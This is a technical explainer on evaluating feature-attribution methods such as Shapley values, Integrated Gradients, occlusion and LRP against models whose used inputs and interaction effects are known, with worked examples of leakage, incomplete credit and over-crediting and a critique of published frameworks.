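# Testing feature attribution on models whose used inputs and interactions are known

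## Attribution, interaction effects and the two errors

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input a score, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to that output. The inputs might be the pixels of a photograph and the output the probability that it shows a bird, or the inputs might be the entries on a loan application and the output the probability that the applicant will repay. People use the scores to debug models, to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, and sometimes to meet a legal duty. In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a bank's proposal to pick those reasons by attribution score.

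Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of that disagreement may come from the methods measuring different things, but two kinds of error are definite enough to prove. A method can give credit to an input that played no part in the output, or it can count an effect that several inputs produce together only in part or more than once. Proving either error requires knowing what the model does with its inputs, and nobody knows that for an ordinary trained network.

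### Why checking an attribution is hard

A training algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights, often many millions of them, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes the rule that the trained network follows, and it may recognise a bird by its beak or by the leaves behind it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the resulting problem as chicken-and-egg, because anyone who already had the true explanation of an output would not need an attribution method. People cannot supply that explanation, because they can point to the bird but cannot say which pixels affected the network's output. Whether a fixed network's output depends on a given pixel is a mathematical fact, though usually one that cannot be established in practice, while how much the pixel contributed depends on how contribution is defined. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the true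 explanation on real-world data ill-defined, which is too strong for the question of whether the output depends on a pixel.

Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly. In one common test, they measure how much of the credit falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, object that the surroundings may also contribute to the output. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, some of the credit went to the leaf, which the network may well have used. In another test, researchers alter the highest-scoring pixels and check whether the output drops. But the altered picture can be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish artefacts of the altered input from faults in the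 model or the attribution method.

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, gives the example of an attribution method that correctly marks a bird's body as important, and a network that still answers "bird" after someone erases the body. The test counts this as an error in the attribution, while Akhavan Rahnama would blame the network. That is also open to doubt, because the network may never have needed the body.

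The indirect tests also contradict one another. Sufficiency keeps only the inputs that an explanation names, and a smaller fall in the output is better. Comprehensiveness erases those inputs, and a larger fall is better. Suppose f = 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂x₃, where each x is 1 if the input is present and 0 if it is missing, so the full output is 1. One explanation names only x₁ and another names only x₂. Keeping x₁ alone leaves an output of 0.4 and keeping x₂ alone leaves 0, so the first explanation does better on sufficiency. Erasing x₁ lowers the output by 0.4 and erasing x₂ lowers it by 0.6, so the second does better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third test, infidelity, can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, so the ranking depends partly on the choice of test.

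In response to such limits, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, evaluate explanations without comparing them to a true one. The opposite approach is to check attributions against a model whose dependence on its inputs is known. Akhavan Rahnama finds that only tests against simple, readable models avoid the blame problem, though these tests have their own limitations.

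### Four formulas and a baseline

Here f is the model, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the input under study, and aᵢ is the score of input i. Most formulas compare x with a situation in which some inputs are absent. A model usually cannot accept a missing input, so the method replaces it with a baseline value bᵢ, such as black for a pixel or the population average for a person's weight. The function v(S) is the output when the inputs in the set S keep their values and all the others are set to their baselines. It equals f(x) when S contains every input and f(b) when S is empty.

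Occlusion removes one input at a time and records the change:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

The idea goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which hid one part of a photograph after another behind a grey square and monitored the classifier's output.

Gradient×Input relies on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input moves by a tiny amount:

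aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the gradient at x

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) interprets this product as a first-order estimate of the effect of moving the input to zero, so zero is the implicit baseline. The estimate fails where the function has flattened out. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the score is also zero.

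Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

In practice a computer replaces the integral by a sum over some 20 to 300 points on the line.

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Put the inputs in a random order, start at the baseline, and switch them one by one to their actual values. The score of input i is the average change in output at the moment it switches:

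aᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the set of all n inputs, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The exact calculation requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about twenty inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley to distinguish it from versions that represent absent inputs differently.

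The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients satisfy completeness, which means that their scores sum to f(x) − f(b), the output at x minus the output at the baseline b. The other two formulas do not satisfy it in general.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of formula. Sarpong and Commey show that for f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives each input ½ when the baseline is (0, 0). With a baseline of (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only x₂ differs between the two points. Both answers are valid relative to their baselines. An all-zero baseline is common, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. For example, nobody has a body weight of zero. If the baseline is the average, a person of average height and weight scores zero on both, even if the model relies heavily on them.

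### Effects that inputs produce together

An interaction effect is the part of the output that appears only when a given set of inputs is present together. The Harsanyi dividend, another borrowing from game theory, measures it:

I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

For a single input this reduces to v({i}) − v(∅), the effect the input has by itself. For two inputs it is v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), which is what the pair adds beyond the two inputs' separate effects. For larger sets, the alternating signs likewise subtract the effects already counted in smaller subsets. The dividends of all the non-empty sets add up to f(x) − f(b), the whole change in output, as *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) sets out.

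Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, illustrate this with an imaginary classifier that recognises a study room. A book adds 3 to the output, and a book, a desk and a lamp together add another 2. With neutral names, and with a fourth input that the function ignores, the classifier becomes

f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂x₃

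Let every input be 1 and every baseline value 0. The output is then 5, and the baseline output is 0. With only x₁ present, the output is 3, and adding just one of x₂ and x₃ leaves it at 3. Without x₁, the output is always 0. The dividend of the set {1,2,3} is therefore 5 − (3 + 3 + 0) + (3 + 0 + 0) − 0 = 2. The dividend of {1} is 3, and every other set has a dividend of zero.

In the random orders used to compute the Shapley scores, input x₂ raises the output only if it switches on after both x₁ and x₃. That happens in a third of all orders, so its score is a third of 2, or 0.67, and the same goes for x₃. Input x₁ always adds its own 3 and gets the remaining third of the interaction, for a total of 3.67. Input x₄ never changes the output, so it scores 0. The four scores sum to 5. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) proves that, in general, the Shapley value divides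 each dividend equally among the members of its set.

These effects depend on both the function and the baseline. If the baseline were (0, 1, 1, 0) instead, switching on x₁ alone would raise the output from 0 to 5, and there would be no interaction effect to share.

Whether the model uses x₄ does not depend on the baseline. An input xᵢ is unused if changing it within the stated domain never changes the output f, whatever values the other inputs take. The domain must be stated because max(0, x − 1), for example, is constant for x between 0 and 1 but depends on x above 1. Being unused is also a stricter condition than being locally irrelevant. An input that the function uses is locally irrelevant to a prediction if it appears in no minimal set of inputs sufficient for that prediction.

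### Leakage, incomplete credit and over-crediting

Leakage is credit given to an unused input, or a share of an interaction effect given to an input outside that interaction. Occlusion produces leakage when it covers inputs in patches. Suppose someone covers x₁ together with x₂, then x₃ together with x₄, and gives both members of each pair the resulting change in output. Covering x₃ and x₄ destroys the interaction and lowers the output from 5 to 3, so each scores 2, although the model does not use x₄. Covering x₁ and x₂ lowers the output from 5 to 0, so each scores 5. The score for x₂ therefore includes the 3 that x₁ produces alone, which is also leakage if one counts an input's own effect as the effect of a set of one.

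Incomplete credit means that the shares of an effect sum to less than the effect. This happens, for example, when a method scores each input by what it adds to the baseline with no other input present, one of the options that *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists. On the four-input function, x₁ then scores 3 and the other inputs score 0, so no input gets credit for the interaction effect of 2.

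Over-crediting is the reverse error, in which the shares sum to more than the effect. Occluding one input at a time gives 5 to x₁ and 2 each to x₂ and x₃, because removing any one of them destroys the interaction. The interaction's effect of 2 is therefore counted three times, and the scores sum to 9 although the output changed by only 5. Deng and colleagues, whose three principles for a faithful attribution cover errors of this kind, prove that occlusion always counts the effect of a set of inputs once for every member. Gradient×Input gives the same scores here because this function is linear in each input when the others are held fixed.

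Two measures put numbers on these errors. The share of absolute credit on unused inputs is

L = (Σ of |aᵢ| over unused inputs) / (Σ of |aᵢ| over all inputs)

It equals one minus the "soft precision" with which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, compare an attribution with a map that marks used inputs 1 and unused inputs 0. The other measure is the gap between the summed scores and the change in output:

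G = Σaᵢ − [f(x) − f(b)]

On the four-input function the methods compare as follows.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Sum | Gap G | Share L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 9 | +4 | 0 |
| Gradient×Input | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 9 | +4 | 0 |
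| Each input present alone | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Occlusion in patches of two | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 14 | +9 | 14% |

Computing the gap G requires only the model's outputs, so it is possible for any network, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it to check that the integral has enough steps. L requires a list of unused inputs, and no such list exists for most trained networks. L also misses leakage from one used input to another, such as the 3 assigned to x₂ in the patches. G can be zero when errors cancel. For f = x₁x₂ − x₃x₄ with all inputs at 1 and a zero baseline, occlusion gives 1, 1, −1 and −1. These sum to the true change of 0, although occlusion has counted both interactions twice.

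A complete method can also leak. In the conditional variant of the Shapley value, v(S) is the average output over the data points that agree with x on the inputs in S. Sundararajan and Najmi apply it to a model that squares its second input and ignores its first. Nearly all the data points are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and a rare one is (5, 5). The output at (5, 5) is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Either input alone identifies this point, so each receives half the difference, about 11.25. G is zero and L is one half. The conditional variant also leaked in a linear model of diabetes progression, where it gave non-zero scores to the seven of ten inputs that the model did not use.

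Some people want this behaviour. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* notes that conditional scores split credit between correlated inputs, and describes zero credit for an algebraically unused input only as "a common intuition". The 11.25 is defensible as a description of which information in the data is associated with the output, but it misstates what the model uses, so someone checking whether a lender relies on a forbidden input would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

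### A used input can score zero

XOR (exclusive or) outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) writes it as x₁(1 − x₂) + x₂(1 − x₁), which expands to x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. At the point (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), each input has an effect of 1 on its own and the pair has an interaction effect of −2. Each input's Shapley value is its own effect plus half the interaction effect, which is 1 − 1 = 0.

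Those zeros are correct for this comparison. The output is 0 at both the input and the baseline, so complete scores must sum to zero, and since the two inputs play identical roles, their scores must be equal. Yet flipping either input, from any starting point, changes the output, so a zero score does not prove that an input is unused. With the baseline at (0, 1) instead, x₁ scores −1. If an input is known to be unused, however, any nonzero score it receives is an error.

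Occlusion gives −1 to each input at (1, 1), for a sum of −2 and a gap of −2. It has again counted the interaction effect twice, but the gap is negative because the effect is negative. "More" and "less" in the definitions of over-crediting and incomplete credit therefore refer to size, and the sign of G alone does not determine which error a method has made.

A zero attribution can also be a mistake. In the same paper, a boosted-tree classifier learned XOR perfectly, but its built-in importance measure, which covers the whole dataset rather than a single output, put all its weight on one input and none on the other.

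### Three things called ground truth

Researchers who test attributions speak of comparing them with the ground truth, and the phrase covers three different things.

In the strictest sense, the inputs a model uses are those its function depends on, which can be established without a theory of credit. A known function and a baseline also determine every interaction effect, but not how to divide an effect among the inputs that produce it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁, which is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline, while the Shapley value gives each input ½. Both attributions are complete and neither leaks, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them somewhat subjective. A known function can therefore be used to detect leakage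 or miscounting, but not to choose between these two attributions.

The phrase can also mean what the experimenter planted in the data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* places circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, trains a network to name the shape, and takes the shape's pixels as the true explanation. This assumes that the network's decision regions coincide with those pixels, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a network might recognise a square by its corners alone. They also trained a network on images with planted objects both at the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on the training data while using only the objects at the edge, so a method that gave the central objects no credit would have described the network correctly, even though it missed objects planted in the data. A network may also respond slightly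 to a background that carries no information about the label.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate these two senses and choose the one based on the model's behaviour. However, they compute something different from both, a numerical score that depends on a chosen definition. For images of artificial birds, they define the "true" importance of a wing or a beak as the fall in the model's output when that part is removed. One of their classifiers reaches an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of only 0.63, but they argue that the true importances remain well defined because they come from the model and not from the labels. That is correct, but the definition is still occlusion applied to parts. On the four-input function, removing one input at a time would give 5, 2, 2 and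 0 as the truth, and the Shapley value would score worse because it counts the interaction effect exactly once. Agreement with such numbers mainly shows how closely a method resembles occlusion.

To know how a model's output depends on its inputs, researchers write a function out in full, tabulate a small Boolean function over all its inputs, set a neural network's weights by hand, or compile a readable program into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Others train networks on data with planted features. These networks are more like ordinary models, but the experimenters then have to find out which of the planted features the network learned to use.

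## Calculations on functions written out in full

When a model is a short formula, a reader can calculate a method's scores by hand and compare them with what the formula does. One such calculation can refute a general claim about a method, but proving a general claim requires an argument that covers every function. Deng and colleagues attempted such an argument for fourteen methods, and a journal published the work a year later as *Unifying Fourteen Post-Hoc Attribution Methods With Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2024). *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) later adopted its definitions.

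### Fourteen methods as rules for sharing effects

The framework rests on the Taylor expansion, which rewrites a smooth function as a sum of terms around a baseline b:

I(κ) = c(κ) × (x₁ − b₁)^κ₁ × … × (xₙ − bₙ)^κₙ

The exponents κ₁, …, κₙ are whole numbers, and the constant c(κ) comes from the derivatives of f at b. An input appears in a term if its exponent is above zero. Resetting any of a term's inputs to its baseline value makes that input's factor zero, which removes the term.

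It follows that the terms containing exactly the inputs in a set S add up to the Harsanyi dividend of S. With only the inputs in T present, the output is f(b) plus the terms that use no input outside T. The Harsanyi dividends are the only numbers that satisfy this for every T, so the two must agree. Deng and colleagues then write each input's score as a weighted sum of the effects:

aᵢ = Σ over S of w(i, S) × I(S)

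Here w(i, S) is the fraction of the effect of S that the method assigns to input i. When S contains only one input, the effect of S is that input's own effect. Methods differ only in the weights w(i, S).

Sundararajan and Najmi use the function (x₁ + x₂)³ to contrast Integrated Gradients with the Shapley value. Multiplied out, it is x₁³ + 3x₁²x₂ + 3x₁x₂² + x₂³, which at the point (5, 1) is 125 + 75 + 15 + 1 = 216. With a zero baseline, the inputs' own effects are 125 and 1, and the interaction effect is 90. The Shapley value splits the 90 equally, which gives scores of 170 and 46. Integrated Gradients divides each term in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ receives two thirds of the 75 and one third of the 15, and the scores are 180 and 36. Occlusion gives the whole 90 to each input, so its scores are 215 and 91, which sum to 306.

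Six of the fourteen methods work backwards through a neural network. They start with a score for the output, divide it among the neurons of the layer before, and repeat this until they reach the inputs. The six are two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Deep Taylor, two versions of DeepLIFT, and Deep SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide the score at each layer. Of the others, Prediction Difference is occlusion averaged over several baselines, and Expected Gradients is Integrated Gradients averaged in the same way. Grad-CAM scores locations in an internal layer of an image classifier.

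Deng and colleagues judge the rules by three principles. First, the scores should account for nearly all the terms of the expansion, which they call low approximation error. Second, a rule should not assign any effect to an input outside the set that produces it, which rules out leakage. Third, the shares of each effect should sum to that effect, which rules out both incomplete credit and over-crediting.

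| Method | What an input receives | Low approximation error | No leakage | Complete allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Its own effect and 1/k of each interaction among k inputs | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients | Its own effect and a share of each interaction term in proportion to its exponent | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | The same as Integrated Gradients, within one layer | yes | yes | yes |
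| Deep SHAP | The same as the Shapley value, within one layer | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | Its own effect and a share of its interactions, with positive and negative inputs treated as two groups | yes | yes | yes |
| Occlusion, Prediction Difference | Its own effect and the whole of every interaction it belongs to | yes | yes | no |
| Patch occlusion | Every effect that involves any input in its patch | yes | no | no |
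| LRP-αβ, Deep Taylor | Its own effect, a share of its interactions, and a share of effects among inputs of the opposite sign | yes | no | yes |
| Gradient×Input, LRP-ε, Grad-CAM | One first-order term | no | yes | yes |

Six methods pass and eight fail, although SJTU XAI Lab, the authors' group, reports seven failures on its page about the journal version. Occlusion and Prediction Difference count an interaction once for every input in it, so they over-credit larger interactions more. If a classifier recognises a shape only when fifty pixels are all present, these methods count the effect fifty times.

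The choice of principles is open to argument. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng et al., 2021) covered seven methods, and its third principle was an unbiased choice of baseline, which the later version replaced with complete allocation. Deng and colleagues also checked whether methods that satisfied the principles did better on two conventional tests. Methods that satisfied all three usually predicted the effect of altering an input better, and on average they were slightly better at placing credit inside a box around the object. Neither result validates the principles, because neither test has a true attribution to compare with. Deng and colleagues do not regard a method that satisfies all three principles as ideal.

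### Leaks from cancellation and from patches

Deep Taylor's leak comes from the way it treats negative contributions. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs zᵢ and a constant, and then applies a function to the sum. In most of the examples here that function is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose the neuron has received a score a. As Deng and colleagues state the rules, LRP-αβ passes backwards

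α × a × zᵢ / (sum of the positive z's) to each input with a positive zᵢ

β × a × zᵢ / (sum of the negative z's) to each input with a negative zᵢ

where α and β are weights chosen in advance. Deep Taylor is the case α = 1, β = 0, so negative contributors get nothing and positive ones divide everything.

The neuron ReLU(1 + 3x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 at the baseline (0, 0) and 3 at (1, 1). Input x₁ has an effect of 3 and x₂ has an effect of −1, with no interaction. Deep Taylor attributes the whole change of 2 to x₁, so x₁'s score includes the −1 that belongs to x₂. Both inputs matter, so someone might dismiss this as a matter of presentation.

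With two layers, the same treatment can give credit to an unused input. Let

f(x₁, x₄) = ReLU(x₁ + x₄) − ReLU(x₄)

and let neither input be negative. Both ReLUs then leave their arguments unchanged, x₄ cancels, and f equals x₁. (If x₄ could be negative, the function would depend on it. At x₁ = 1 and x₄ = −2, for example, f is 0.) At the point (1, 1), the first hidden neuron has the value 2, the second has the value 1, and the output is 1. Deep Taylor starts with a score of 1 at the output. The first neuron contributes +2 and the second −1, so the first receives the entire score. That neuron has two equal inputs, x₁ and x₄, and each gets ½.

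Half the credit has gone to x₄, which the function does not use. The scores still sum to 1, the true change in output, so the completeness gap G is zero. The error occurred at the first backward step. If the two hidden neurons had received 2 and −1, the first would have passed 1 to each input and the second −1 to x₄, so the credit for x₄ would have cancelled, as x₄ does in the formula. LRP-ε assigns these scores because it divides a neuron's score in proportion to all its weighted inputs, including negative ones. Gradient×Input, occlusion and the Shapley value also give 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₄.

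LRP-αβ behaves differently on this function when α = 2 and β = −1. x₄ still gets 0, but x₁ gets 2 although the output is only 1. The hidden neurons receive 2 and −1, and because they have no negative inputs, the factor α = 2 doubles everything they pass back. The table marks LRP-αβ as complete, but here it over-credits x₁. It is complete when each neuron has contributions of both signs and α and β sum to one, or when α is 1 and at least one contribution is positive.

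Patch occlusion leaks because it gives every input in a patch the same score, as it did on the four-input function. If the model uses only one pixel in an 8 × 8 patch, 63 of the 64 equal scores go to unused pixels. An analyst can avoid this error by treating the patch as a single input with a single score, but then learns nothing about individual pixels. There is no similar fix for Deep Taylor, because its leak depends on the signs of weights inside the network.

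### When one input copies another

Deng and colleagues analyse Baseline Shapley, a version of the Shapley value that passes. Other versions average the output over many possible values for an absent input, so the result depends on where those values come from. Independent replacement draws them from the data without regard to the inputs that are present. Much of the literature calls the resulting scores marginal or interventional Shapley values. Conditional replacement, which leaked in the earlier examples, uses only data points that agree with x on the present inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that the two give the same scores for every model only if the inputs are statistically independent.

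Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the smallest example of the difference. The model is f = x₁. Both inputs are binary, 0 and 1 are equally common, and x₂ always has the same value as x₁. At the point (1, 1) the outputs for each set of present inputs are:

| Inputs present | Conditional replacement | Independent replacement |
|---|---|---|
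| none | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | ½ |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under conditional replacement, x₂ adds ½ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so x₁ and x₂ each score ¼. Under independent replacement, x₂ never adds anything, so it scores 0 and x₁ scores ½.

In the conditional column, x₂ receives ¼ even though f does not use it, because learning x₂ reveals x₁ and so changes the expected output. This is consistent with the Shapley value's guarantee that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing. Janzing and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to the table of outputs v(S), not to the model f.

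They consider the ¼ an error. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the world outside. To measure an input's effect, one should therefore set it by hand and let the others vary as they normally do, which is what independent replacement does. In theory, SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley attributions, was meant to use conditional averages, but in practice it approximated them with independent replacement. Other researchers were trying to improve the approximation, but Janzing and colleagues argued that it was already the correct method. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used tools now use independent replacement by default.

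The experiments by Janzing and colleagues add less than their argument does. They took linear models, assumed that an input's true contribution is its coefficient times its distance from its average, and measured how far each kind of Shapley value departed from that. In one test, repeated a thousand times, they drew four measurements at random from a smartphone dataset and used three to predict the fourth. But for a linear model, Shapley values with independent replacement equal the assumed truth by algebra, so the comparison was bound to favor them. The exception is the inputs whose coefficients they had set to zero, because the true score of those inputs is known to be zero without any theory of contribution.

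Sundararajan and Najmi also describe a problem with estimating conditional scores from data. If no other data point shares any of the explained point's exact values, as often happens with continuous measurements, any one value identifies the point. The first input in each order then receives all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every input the same score, whatever the function is. In their linear model of diabetes progression, a tiny amount of noise in the data would make the conditional scores of all ten inputs identical. Averaging over nearby points instead of exact matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on the definition of "nearby", and Sundararajan and Najmi find no clear way to choose it.

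The main objection to independent replacement is that it evaluates the model on inputs that cannot occur. The ½ for "x₂ present" in the table, for example, requires evaluating f at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a combination that never appears in the data. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, argues that a model's output at such points has little practical relevance and that the resulting scores can mislead when inputs are strongly dependent. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) acknowledges that independent replacement gives zero to every unused input. It still prefers conditional values, arguing that trained models tend to use every input to some degree and that an agent's response to an impossible state has no meaning.

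Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it still received credit under conditional values because it is correlated with the inputs the model used. Chen and colleagues consider this useful when a lender removes a forbidden input and the model reconstructs it from other inputs, because conditional values can reveal the connection.

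They then give one application for each side. For a lending model, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, changed up to ten of them to their averages in that order, and recorded the fall in the predicted log odds of default. Independent replacement produced a much larger fall. This result, too, follows largely from algebra, because in a logistic regression, setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly that feature's score under independent replacement.

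Conditional values did better in the second application. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped. But the model was used here only as a means of finding what caused the simulated response. Chen and colleagues could also spread the credit by switching to an elastic net, a regression that tends to keep correlated inputs together, while keeping independent replacement.

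Much of the disagreement depends on the choice of domain. On the two points that occur in the copying example, the functions x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 are identical, and conditional replacement gives all three the same scores of ¼ and ¼. Independent replacement gives ½ and 0 to the first, 0 and ½ to the second, and ¼ and ¼ to the third. It can distinguish them only because it evaluates them at points outside the data. If the domain contained only the two points that occur, x₂ could not be changed while x₁ was held fixed, and both inputs would meet the definition of an unused input, even in f = x₁. If the domain includes all four combinations, x₂ is the only unused input in f = x₁, and the ¼ that conditional replacement gives it is leakage.

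### AND and OR

All the leaks above give credit to inputs outside an effect. Two logical functions show what happens when a method sends an effect to the right inputs in the wrong amount. AND is 1 when both inputs are 1, and OR is 1 when at least one of them is. Both can be written with a single ReLU:

AND(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

OR(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

At the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), each output rises from 0 to 1.

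| | Own effects | Interaction effect | Occlusion and Gradient×Input | Shapley value and Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 (sum 2) | ½, ½ (sum 1) |
| OR | 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0 (sum 0) | ½, ½ (sum 1) |

Removing either input from AND makes the output 0, so occlusion gives each input 1. Removing one input from OR changes nothing because the other is enough, so occlusion gives each input 0. Removing both inputs changes the output by 1 in both functions, but the attributions sum to 2 for AND and 0 for OR. Both errors occur because occlusion counts the interaction effect twice. This effect is 1 in AND. In OR it is −1, because each input alone produces the full change and adding their individual effects would count that change twice.

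Gradient×Input gives the same numbers through a different calculation. At (1, 1) the ReLU in AND is active, so the slope is 1 for each input, while the ReLU in OR is off, so the slope is 0. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). AND is flat along the first half and rises along the second, and OR does the reverse, so the average slope for each input is ½ in both functions. Deep Taylor gives ½ to each input on AND. On OR it gives 0 to both, because the hidden neuron has the value 0 at (1, 1) and contributes nothing positive to the output. None of the output is then attributed to the inputs, although the table marks Deep Taylor as complete.

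The errors grow with more inputs. AND of k inputs is ReLU(x₁ + … + x_k − (k − 1)), and its occlusion scores sum to k. Integrated Gradients gives each input 1/k in theory, but the function has a slope only along the last 1/k of the line. For k = 100, a sum over the midpoints of 20 equal steps misses that stretch, so every input scores 0. The completeness gap G would reveal this error.

### How far the framework holds

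Deng and colleagues checked their formulas experimentally for seven of the fourteen methods. They trained two kinds of model on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and measured the relative difference between the scores each method produced and those the framework predicts. On second-order polynomials, the difference was 0 for all but Integrated Gradients (0.12%) and Expected Gradients (0.16%), where it came from approximating the integral. On a three-layer network with smooth sigmoid neurons, the difference was again 0 for Gradient×Input and ranged from 0.82% for Integrated Gradients to 2.69% for Prediction Difference among the other methods.

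These small errors are weaker evidence than they appear. Deng and colleagues could not calculate every term of the expansion, so they used only the first- and second-order terms. They also placed the baseline at a random shift from the input. If the shift is small, a second-order expansion will fit almost any smooth function well. Little can be inferred from this result about using a black image as the baseline, where interactions among many pixels could matter. The zero error for Gradient×Input is not evidence, because the predicted score and the method's formula are the same expression.

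The table's entry for Gradient×Input is also flawed. Deng and colleagues mark the method as not covering the higher-order terms but as allocating every effect completely. Their third principle requires the shares of every interaction effect to sum to that effect, which is impossible if the method allocates none of it. The second mark makes sense only if the principle applies just to the terms a method covers.

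The larger difficulty is that the framework expands f around the baseline, while the proof for Gradient×Input expands it around the input. The first-order terms of these two expansions differ. For the four-input function 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1, 1), a gradient taken at the zero baseline gives scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0, which leave out the interaction. But Gradient×Input takes the gradient at the input, and its scores of 5, 2, 2 and 0 count the interaction three times.

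Differentiating one term of the expansion around a zero baseline gives a correct rule for Gradient×Input. The derivative with respect to xᵢ, multiplied by xᵢ, equals κᵢ times the term, so the scores across all inputs count each term as many times as the sum of its exponents. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), where every term's exponents sum to 3, the scores are 540 and 108, which total 648, three times the output. Where no exponent exceeds 1, the rule is the same as occlusion's. On such functions, Gradient×Input should therefore pass the table's first principle and fail its third, the reverse of the published verdict. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input, which divides each term's count by the sum of its exponents, so the shares of each term add up to the term itself.

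The Taylor expansion can also fail for functions with kinks. AND in its ReLU form is flat at (0, 0), so all its derivatives there are zero, and the expansion around that point predicts an output of 0 at (1, 1), where the output is 1. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion does not apply to ReLU networks, but suggest that a smooth approximation to ReLU gives insight into them. The rules for occlusion and the Shapley value still work without derivatives, because the Harsanyi dividends require only the model's outputs with different sets of inputs present. The rule for Integrated Gradients requires the exponents of the expansion's terms, which are not available for AND in this form.

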